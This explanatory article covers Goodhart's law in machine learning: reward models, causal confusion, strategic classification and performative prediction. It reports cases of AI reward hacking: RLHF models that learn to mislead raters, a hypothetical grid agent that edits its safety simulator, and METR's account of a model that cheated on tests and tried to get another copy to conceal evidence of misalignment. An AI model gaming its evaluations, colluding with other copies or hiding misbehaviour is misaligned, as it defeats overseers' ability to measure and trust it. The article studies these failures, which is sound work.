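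Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between approval and correctness in an experiment with human participants. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method the chatbot company uses. The models in the experiment had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The first task was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was trained against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another was trained against a general reward model built from votes on a public chatbot-comparison site. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems, each with an average of about 34 tests that decided whether a solution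 was correct. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then had people judge work the models had produced before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced the work.

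| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Incorrect programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

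A model that had overfitted to its raters would lose its advantage with new people, but these models won approval from people whose ratings were not used in training. Their incorrect programs also passed tests that were not used in training. The gains in the proxy generalized very well, but they were gains only in approval.

The programming result is especially useful because the reward was an exact rule, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain it. The results for passages are less clear, since a poorly fitted reward model could explain part of why correctness didn't improve. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people much less often, so the training method was not at fault.

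This is weak Goodhart for correctness, as defined earlier, because correctness stalled but didn't fall. Users could still be worse off, since they would accept more wrong answers. The students also worked under time limits. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and still made more mistakes, but reviewers with hours to spare might have made fewer.

Automatic checks aren't affected by human impatience, but they can still omit most of what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe every such reward as a lossy compression of the goal. A checker that scores only the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this tie is not hacking, because the proxy doesn't score the fabrication higher. But if fabrication is easier to learn, nothing in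 the reward stops training from producing it.

### When a wrong proxy becomes dangerous

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most recorded reward hacking has been harmless, and ask when it would be catastrophic. For rewards based only on outcomes, they conclude that this depends on how capable the agent is compared with how much its reward conveys about the goal.

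An agent that acts at random in a complicated world rarely achieves anything, good or bad. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over. A very capable agent with an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that reward, and most arrangements of the world are terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. In their example, an agent that runs software for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

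The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them. The paper's main theorem concerns the number of tricks they would have to anticipate. If the agent is to stay above the threshold $V^\dagger$, the reward must carry at least this much information about the goal:

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the goal when the agent optimizes the best reward that contains no information about it. $D$ is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify enough of them that at least one will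 be possible.

If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, then $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the reward must contain at least 4 million bits of information about the goal. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the chatbot company would need at least 4 million comparisons, but it has 10,000.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the requirement isn't necessarily prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues think it is, and suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only has to identify any one safe outcome, which takes about 10 bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe, and would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

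The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others. But someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and argues that this wouldn't help much, because if one outcome in a group is unreachable, the others probably are too. This argument holds only if the groups are narrow. If a few broad principles determined the value of most outcomes, $p$ would be much larger and the requirement much smaller.

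Unlike the theorems about hidden errors and disagreeing raters, this one sets a requirement that enough accurate data could meet, because it concerns how much information the designer has about the goal. But if evaluators can't tell two outcomes apart, even a billion of their comparisons would provide no information about the difference between them.

With less information than that, the designers can still benefit by limiting how much the agent optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, optimizing some reward by some moderate amount does better than the best uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it requires only that some of the equally good uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The gain from the school's first 40 extra hours of arithmetic is an example. The theorem guarantees that a safe amount of optimization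 exists but doesn't specify what it is.

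## Correlations that fail when acted upon

A company might find that its chatbot's longer answers are better on average, but making an answer longer wouldn't necessarily improve it. Some answers are long because they contain a lot of information, and padding an answer doesn't add information.

Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X)$ for the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to have some value, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the distribution of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to that value. A proxy fitted to existing cases estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, but an optimizer that changes $X$ needs an estimate of $P(Y \mid do(X))$.

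### Long answers and padded answers

Suppose answers vary in how informative they are, $I$. Informative answers take more words, so length is $L = I + \text{noise}$, where $I$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Readers value information but slightly dislike extra words, so quality is $Q = I - 0.1L$.

The company records the length and quality of an unlimited number of answers and fits a line. Its slope is

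$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Q, L)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \frac{1 - 0.1 \times 2}{2} = 0.4$$

If the company takes this as the effect of length, it will expect padding an answer with 4 units of text to raise quality by 1.6. But padding leaves $I$ unchanged, so quality falls by 0.4.

Held-out answers wouldn't reveal the problem. They come from the same source, so they give the same slope, and the line explains 39% of the variation in quality in both sets. The prediction also fails at common lengths, whereas in the homework example it failed because six hours was an unusual amount. Padding an average answer by 1 unit gives it a very common length, but the line predicts that quality will rise by 0.4 when it actually falls by 0.1.

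The same line works well for choosing among existing answers. The longest of 1,000 would typically be about 4.6 units longer than average and 1.8 better, as the line predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant draw this distinction by reserving the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where someone intervenes rather than only selects. A chatbot in training can select, by learning to give its more informative answers more often, or intervene, by learning to pad its answers, which is probably easier.

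### What observation leaves open

The company can't find the effect of padding by collecting more data on length and quality. If length had a variance of 2 and itself improved answers, with $Q = 0.4L$ plus independent normal noise of variance 0.5, length and quality would have exactly the same joint distribution as before, but padding by 4 units would raise quality by 1.6.

Recording informativeness as well helps only if the company knows what causes what. A regression on both variables gives length a coefficient of −0.1, which is the right answer if informativeness determines length. But if writing more makes the chatbot think of more to include, so that $I = 0.5L$ plus noise of variance 0.5, all three variables would again have the same joint distribution, and requiring an extra 4 units of length would add 1.6.

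Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a system with one equation for each observed variable, which determines that variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. They sort questions about the system into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining (what would have happened if someone had acted differently).

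Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every system, answers at one layer don't determine all the answers at the layer above. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because every system has a counterpart with the same observational probabilities but different effects of intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*.

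A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

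| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who happened to take it or not | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone had to take it, or nobody could | 25% | 40% |

The doctors are choosing well, but an official who saw only the 74% and the 32% might give the drug to everyone.

Causal inference remains possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. Much of their work concerns when the effect of an intervention can be found from observational data combined with assumptions about which variables affect which. The other way to find the effect is to experiment. The chatbot company couldn't establish whether padding reduced quality through observation alone, however much data it collected, but if it padded a random 1,000 of 2,000 answers by 4 units and measured the quality of all 2,000, it would typically find the loss of 0.4 to within about 0.08.

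### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project that came close to acting on such a correlation in the mid-1990s. The project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

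A system that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The data gave the risk of death for asthmatics under the usual care. The hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home, which is $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{outpatient}))$. If the hospital had followed the rule, it would have taken away the care that made the rule true.

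Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained newer models on 9,847 patients from the project and held out another 4,352 for testing. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The held-out patients had received the usual care too, so a test on them would favour keeping the asthma rule. Deleting the rule to protect patients would probably lower the measured accuracy slightly.

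The project chose logistic regression for patients, even though it had learned the same pattern as the neural networks, because researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to correct the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Their correction relied on medical knowledge about why asthmatics survived. A trial that randomly sent some asthmatics home would have measured the risk directly, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing care is usually unethical.

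### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Reward models can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this, using simulated robots whose true reward the researchers knew.

They started with an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave them runs of varying quality. The true reward then decided which run in each pair was better, with no labelling errors. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons and optimized a new policy against it for a million steps. On the largest datasets, the network chose the better run in 93% to 98% of held-out pairs, about as often as in training. The policies mostly failed anyway:

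| Task | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

With the largest datasets, the learned rewards scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so weak optimization didn't cause the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, and the policy exploited this by moving much faster than in any of those runs. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, but this remedy requires knowing which inputs those are.

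The feeding robot failed differently. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot then moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. This is bad extrapolation, like the homework line, and more data helped a lot. In another task, with a simple running robot, the larger datasets mostly corrected the learned reward.

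Because the network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on, sufficiently varied data could in principle have fixed the failures on all these tasks. Tien and colleagues also tested the feeding robot with information about the food withheld from the reward network. Success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

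Two common remedies didn't help. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse. In a preliminary trial of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour, but the policies still performed poorly. Each round added only ten runs to the existing data, so more feedback of this kind might work.

In some datasets, the intended feature and an unintended one always occur together, so the data cannot show which one matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent meant to collect coins may learn to run right instead. Adding more levels of the same design, however many, would provide no evidence against running right.

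### Reward models designed to ignore length

Early fixes for chatbots dealt with length directly, for example by penalizing it or by balancing the comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model to satisfy a more general condition, counterfactual invariance: changing only an irrelevant attribute of an answer shouldn't change its reward.

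In the padding example, a length-invariant reward would predict no change from 4 extra units of padding. That is slightly wrong, since the padding lowers quality by 0.4, but it removes the incentive to pad. Requiring invariance works by adding the causal assumption that length doesn't matter in itself, which the comparisons could not have supplied.

Designers can't always list the irrelevant attributes in advance. To avoid needing such a list, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only one part, meant to hold the causes of people's preferences, feeds the reward. An extra predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. Yang and colleagues tested this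 with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and dialogue. They report more accurate reward models, better chatbots after reinforcement learning, and less sensitivity to length and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

These results suggest that the method is useful, but not that it can tell causes from correlations. Training moves whatever predicts preferences out of the part that the reward ignores. In the padding example, length predicts quality, so if the model can't recognize informativeness directly, training would push length into the part that the reward uses. The method also limits how much information that part can hold. This limit may discard some weak correlations, but it doesn't distinguish a strong correlation from a cause.

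Even a perfect causal model of preferences would reproduce raters' mistakes. Yang and colleagues call a feature spurious if it has no causal relation to people's labels. If raters choose longer answers because they like length, then length is a cause of the labels and doesn't count as spurious, so training with the model would still reward padding.

### Policies that changed the relation they relied on

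Central banks made a similar inference when they tried to control whichever measure of money had tracked national income most steadily. The two could have moved together because more money led people to spend more, or because people with rising incomes borrowed more and held more money. If rising incomes were the cause, restricting money would have much less effect on income than the correlation implied.

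A policy can also break a relation that everyone has understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds many in one area, they slow the wind, and the old measurements no longer apply there.

In economics this problem is known as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy partly reflect what people expect from that policy. Inflation and unemployment are the usual illustration. Suppose unemployment, in percent, is

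$$5 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

In a hypothetical economy, inflation has varied unpredictably around 2% for decades, so people expect 2%. Unemployment has averaged 5%, and each extra point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. A government that reads this as a permanent trade-off raises inflation to 6%, hoping for 3% unemployment. Unemployment falls to 3% only until people come to expect 6% inflation, then returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

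People in this example stop being surprised by inflation, but they aren't trying to defeat the policy, as someone gaming a score might. An experiment would also have to test the policy the government means to adopt, because a single year of unexpected inflation would have confirmed the trade-off.

### Whether this is one more distribution shift

All these cases are shifts between the old data and the new, but padding breaks the fixed relation between input and outcome that the theory of covariate shift assumes. Before any padding, answers of length 4 had an average quality of 1.6. If the company pads every answer by 4 units, the average quality of answers of that length is −0.4, because most of them are ordinary answers with filler.

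New data won't necessarily correct the mistake either. Since padding adds the same amount to every answer, a line fitted to the padded answers still has a slope of 0.4. The company would conclude that it should pad again, and would lose another 0.4 by doing so. Pooling equal numbers of old and new answers would still give a positive slope, of about 0.07. The company could find the real effect by comparing average quality before and after the change, provided nothing else had changed. This comparison is an experiment, and it works because the company knows its own action caused the difference in length.

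The objection is stronger for reward models that take the whole answer as input. If the text contains everything that determines quality, the same text has the same quality whether the chatbot wrote it naturally or padded it. The relation between text and quality therefore stays fixed, and a flexible model with enough examples of padded answers could learn to score them lower. The problem is then too few relevant training examples, as in most of Tien and colleagues' tasks.

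That doesn't help the hospital, whose records described patients under a treatment it was about to change, or the government, which had no record of expected inflation. Wang, Richardson and Robins note in *Causal Inference* (2025) that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those for describing associations. One such assumption is that the inputs contain everything that matters. High accuracy on held-out cases is no evidence for this assumption, because the asthma rule would also have been accurate on them.

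## People and systems that adapt to the measure

A borrower who knows how a bank scores applicants has a reason to try to raise the score itself, unlike the people in the inflation example.

Guarantees against overfitting assume that cases come from the same source whichever rule the designer picks. When the cases are people who know the rule and care about the result, the population changes with the rule. A bank with complete records of everyone who applied under last year's rule still has no records of how people will apply under the rule it is about to publish.

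### A published rule as a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game. Its opening example is a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

In the game, the school first publishes a rule $f$, which gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant whose true features are $x$ then presents the features $y$ that maximize

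$$f(y) - c(x, y)$$

where $c$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, so a rejected applicant will change only if it costs less than 2 to get in. The school's aim is to classify people correctly by their original features.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 10, and their true scores are spread evenly. Applicants with a true score of at least 5 repay, and the rest default. Each applicant can inflate their score by up to 2 points without becoming any more able to repay. A cut-off of 5 admits everyone with a true score of 3 or more, so two in seven borrowers default. Raising the cut-off to 7 fixes this, because the applicants who can reach 7 are exactly those with a true score of 5 or more.

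The repair fails if only half the applicants can inflate their scores, because a reported score of 6 might be a true 6 or an inflated 4. The table gives mistakes as a share of all applicants.

| Cut-off | Everyone can inflate: wrongly accepted | Half can inflate: wrongly accepted | Half can inflate: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

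When half of applicants can inflate their scores, no cut-off brings total mistakes below 10%. Moving the cut-off between 5 and 7 only changes who is harmed by the mistakes. At 7, people who can't inflate need a true score of 7 to get a loan, while everyone else needs 5. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) warns that classification can become more unfair when one group finds it easier to game the rule than another.

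The lender knew the whole population, including how many people could inflate their scores, so none of these mistakes comes from sampling error. But it didn't know which applicants could inflate their scores, so it couldn't use a cut-off of 7 for them and 5 for the others.

Even a designer who knows what it costs people to change their state can use data to choose a rule. Suppose each state has a price, as owning a given number of books does, and moving to a more expensive state costs the difference. Hardt and colleagues show that the best rule is a cut-off on price. Their algorithm computes who would be accepted under each possible cut-off after people adjust, and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. With enough examples, the chosen rule performs arbitrarily close to the best possible published rule, though even that rule may perform poorly.

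For more general costs, they prove that getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even if the designer has the correct label for every member of the population.

### Retraining until the rule stops changing

A lender that can't predict how people will respond could publish a rule, collect new data and refit. Suppose everyone can inflate their score by up to 2 points, scores come in tenths, and the lender starts with a cut-off of 5. Applicants with true scores from 3 to 5 all report exactly 5, and nearly all of them default, so the lender refits and raises the cut-off to 5.1. The same thing happens at the new cut-off, and it creeps upward with each refit.

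The cut-off stops at 6. The people who report exactly 6 now have true scores from 4 to 6, and slightly more than half of them repay, so rejecting them looks like a mistake. The lender therefore keeps accepting everyone with a true score from 4 to 5. These people make up about 10% of applicants, and they all default. A cut-off of 7 would prevent all mistakes, but the lender would have to raise the cut-off even though its latest data suggest it shouldn't.

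Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let $\theta$ be the rule's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases when that rule is in force, and $\ell$ the loss on a case $z$. The best rule minimizes

$$E_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

where $\theta$ appears twice, because changing the rule also changes the cases. Retraining ignores this. It holds the cases fixed at $D(\theta_t)$, the ones the current rule produced, and finds the rule that fits them best. A rule is stable if retraining on its own cases returns the same rule.

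Retraining converges to a single stable rule under three conditions:

- The loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$ as the rule moves away from its best fit (strong convexity).
- The slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the rule or in the data (smoothness).
- Changing the rule by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/\beta$.

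Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest example, everyone's outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise finds no guarantee of convergence outside these conditions. The lender's yes-or-no rule settled even though it doesn't meet them.

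Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable rules lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the best one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. This distance is small when people respond weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst rule available when they respond strongly.

For example, a bus company owns 10 buses, and running $\theta$ of them costs $\theta^2/2$. Each bus earns $0.8\theta$, because more people travel by bus when the service is frequent. With all 10 running, each earns 8 and the profit is 80 − 50 = 30. An analyst who treats 8 per bus as fixed finds that 8 buses would be most profitable. The company cuts the service to 8, each bus then earns only 6.4, and the profit falls to 19.2. The analyst next recommends 6.4 buses (some run part-time), and so on down to none, where profit is zero, its lowest possible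 value.

Every analysis in this example used perfect data. The three conditions also hold, with $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The stable rule and the best rule can differ by at most 16 buses, but the company has only 10, so this limit rules nothing out. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with finite samples, retraining comes close to the stable rule if each round collects enough new data and somewhat stricter conditions hold. For the bus company, more data would only make retraining reach zero more reliably.

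Even the rule with the smallest prediction error may not be what anyone wants. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges more to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. A risky customer defaults with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, and the bank predicts $0.5 + \theta$. The stable rule has $\theta = 0.25$. It predicts that 75% of these customers will default, and 75% do. If the bank's safe customers mirror the risky ones, the rule with the smallest error has $\theta = 0.33$. It predicts 83%, and 77% default. The bank's error is smaller because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less uncertain, but more of its risky customers default.

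### Fitting a rule to the response it will get

Instead of chasing the response, a statistician can build it into the fit. Hennessy and Goodhart give a procedure for regression when she has clean past data and knows what manipulation will cost future applicants:

1. Take a candidate set of coefficients.
2. Change the past data as people would have changed them if those coefficients had been public.
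3. Choose the coefficients that fit best after this change.

Suppose her formula adds 2 points to a prediction for each unit of some feature, and inflating the feature by $a$ units lowers an applicant's payoff by $2a^2$. The applicant's net gain is $2a - 2a^2$, which is largest at $a = 0.5$, so everyone inflates by half a unit and every prediction comes out 1 point too high. Hennessy and Goodhart call this Goodhart bias. She can correct it by subtracting 1 from the formula's constant term and leaving the slope unchanged, much as the lender moved its cut-off from 5 to 7.

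The correction is different if the cost of inflating a value depends on the percentage change, which may suit financial statements better. People with larger true values then inflate by more, so the slope has to be lower. If inflating a true value of $x$ by $a$ costs $2a^2/x$, a published slope of about 1.46 gives the same results on the inflated data as a slope of 2 gave on clean data.

Predictions are then as good as if nobody had manipulated the feature, but everyone still manipulates it. Each applicant in the first example spends 0.5 on inflating the feature and gains nothing overall, because the formula has already discounted it. Anyone who stopped would get a prediction 1 point too low. The statistician doesn't bear this loss, so she has too little reason to choose a formula with smaller coefficients, which would make manipulation less worthwhile.

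All of this depends on knowing the costs, and clean past data contain no information about them. Testing the formula on held-out parts of the same data wouldn't expose the problem either. In one version of their abstract, Hennessy and Goodhart write that standard cross-validation, which does this repeatedly, fails to detect Goodhart bias.

### Paying people in Nairobi to look rich

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the costs of manipulation in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that resembled the digital lenders common there, which base credit scores on how people use their phones. Regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them.

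In some weeks of the experiment, participants earned nothing for changing their behaviour, so the researchers could compare undistorted records with a survey of income and other traits. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The researchers judged how hard each behaviour was to change by how much people responded. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. Manipulation was also 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile as for those at the 10th.

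Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned either a standard rule, fitted to the clean records, or a robust rule that allowed for the measured costs. Only some participants saw the rule's exact weights. For income, the standard rule subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut this to about 0.1 cents and moved some weight to texts sent in the evening.

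The table gives typical errors in the weekly payment, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records, no reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, rule shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The robust rule did slightly worse than the standard rule on clean records, but 13% better once people could see the rules. Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report that openness raises error by only about 8% with their method, but this compares the robust rule in the open with the standard rule in secret. The robust rule's own error rose by 13% when people could see it.

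The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The comparison with visible rules uses only 252 weekly records for the standard rule and 216 for the robust one. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, even on clean records. Participants who saw the income rules made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rules rewarded, but the standard errors were 9 calls and 15 texts.

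The researchers also simulated retraining, in a case they chose to show how badly it can go. The standard rule's squared error was 0.27 on clean data and nearly 4,000 once people responded. Refitting to all the data so far brought it down to 1.96 after a thousand rounds, while the robust method reached 1.94 without retraining. The robust method's error was 10.8 when the cost estimates were twice too high and some interactions were left out, so it needs decent estimates. Running an experiment to get them will rarely be practical. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people from various backgrounds to guess the costs. The guesses were too low on average but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured values.

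Differences in people's ability to manipulate a measure can hurt prediction, but they can also help if the people who manipulate it most easily are the ones the rule is meant to find, because the manipulation then helps identify them.

### When a higher score is a real improvement

So far every change to a score has been fake. Suppose instead that the lender's applicants raise their scores by paying off old debts, which makes them as likely to repay as anyone else with the same score. A cut-off of 5 is then perfect, because everyone who starts at 3 or above reaches it and repays. A cut-off of 7 would turn away applicants who start between 3 and 5, all of whom would have repaid under the lower cut-off.

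The lender's original data and the scores that people report are the same in both cases, but the right cut-off depends on whether raising the score causes repayment or only accompanies it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that a rule encourages improvement only if it rewards features that affect the outcome, and that identifying those features generally takes causal analysis. Methods that treat every response as gaming can be too strict, as the cut-off of 7 would be here.

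As with padded answers, designers therefore need experiments or assumptions about causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes work that uses the published rules themselves as experiments. For example, a lender could change its cut-off and then check whether the people who raised their scores in response repaid their loans.

Miller and colleagues add that "gaming" and "improvement" often also express a moral judgement. A pupil who studies only what is on the exam has learned something, and people who know what she did can still disagree about whether it was gaming.

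### A model that finds ways to score

People who evaluate AI systems now have to make this judgement about those systems. METR (2026), an organization that measures what advanced AI models can do, had to make it in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. The measured time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

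| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Part of the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. More such tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't close the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which comes from a decision about what counts as success. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

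Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category requires someone with different aims who responds to the proxy. A model searching for high scores may not qualify. It may only be a strong optimizer, which finds a flaw in a test because exploiting it raises the score, just as best-of-$N$ finds answers that a reward model overrates.

The difference affects what evaluators can learn from their tests. If the model is only an optimizer, they can inspect its highest scores and fix the flaw they find, and the fix will keep working. They can also measure how often it cheats in a sample of runs and expect a similar rate on similar tasks. An adversary takes the evaluators into account, so it may respond to a fix by looking for a flaw they haven't noticed, and it may cheat rarely in tests only because it recognizes them. In that case, more test runs wouldn't help predict its behaviour elsewhere, for the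 same reason that the bank's old records were no guide to applicants who had read the new rule.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed. Its misbehaviour was fairly overt, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Both facts fit an optimizer that pursues the score without much regard for who is watching. But the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. Something indifferent to its evaluators would have no reason to hide anything from them. (OpenAI had a right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

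Behaviour can also adapt to a measure without any model intending to deceive. If a developer rewards high scores and penalizes the cheating it detects, training will favour the cheating it misses. The developer's checks then shape each new model, as the lender's cut-off shaped the applicants' scores, even if no model's reasoning involves the checks. So evaluators need to know whether the behaviour they measure has had a chance to adapt to their methods, with or without any intent to deceive.

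METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, because penalizing bad intentions there could teach a model to stop writing them down. METR is reassured that OpenAI caught and reported misbehaviour, and says it could become more worried about future models that show much less of it, because they may have learned to evade detection.

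## Held-out tests, early stopping and more data

Held-out tests are the usual way to detect overfitting. Two common ways to reduce it are stopping training early and collecting more examples. The reason each remedy works may not hold when the proxy itself is flawed.

### What cancels in a held-out test

A model's score is the sum of the goal, the specification error and the sampling error. For a model scored on its training data and again on held-out data,

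$$\text{training score} = G + e_{\text{spec}} + e_{\text{train}} \qquad \text{held-out score} = G + e_{\text{spec}} + e_{\text{held-out}}$$

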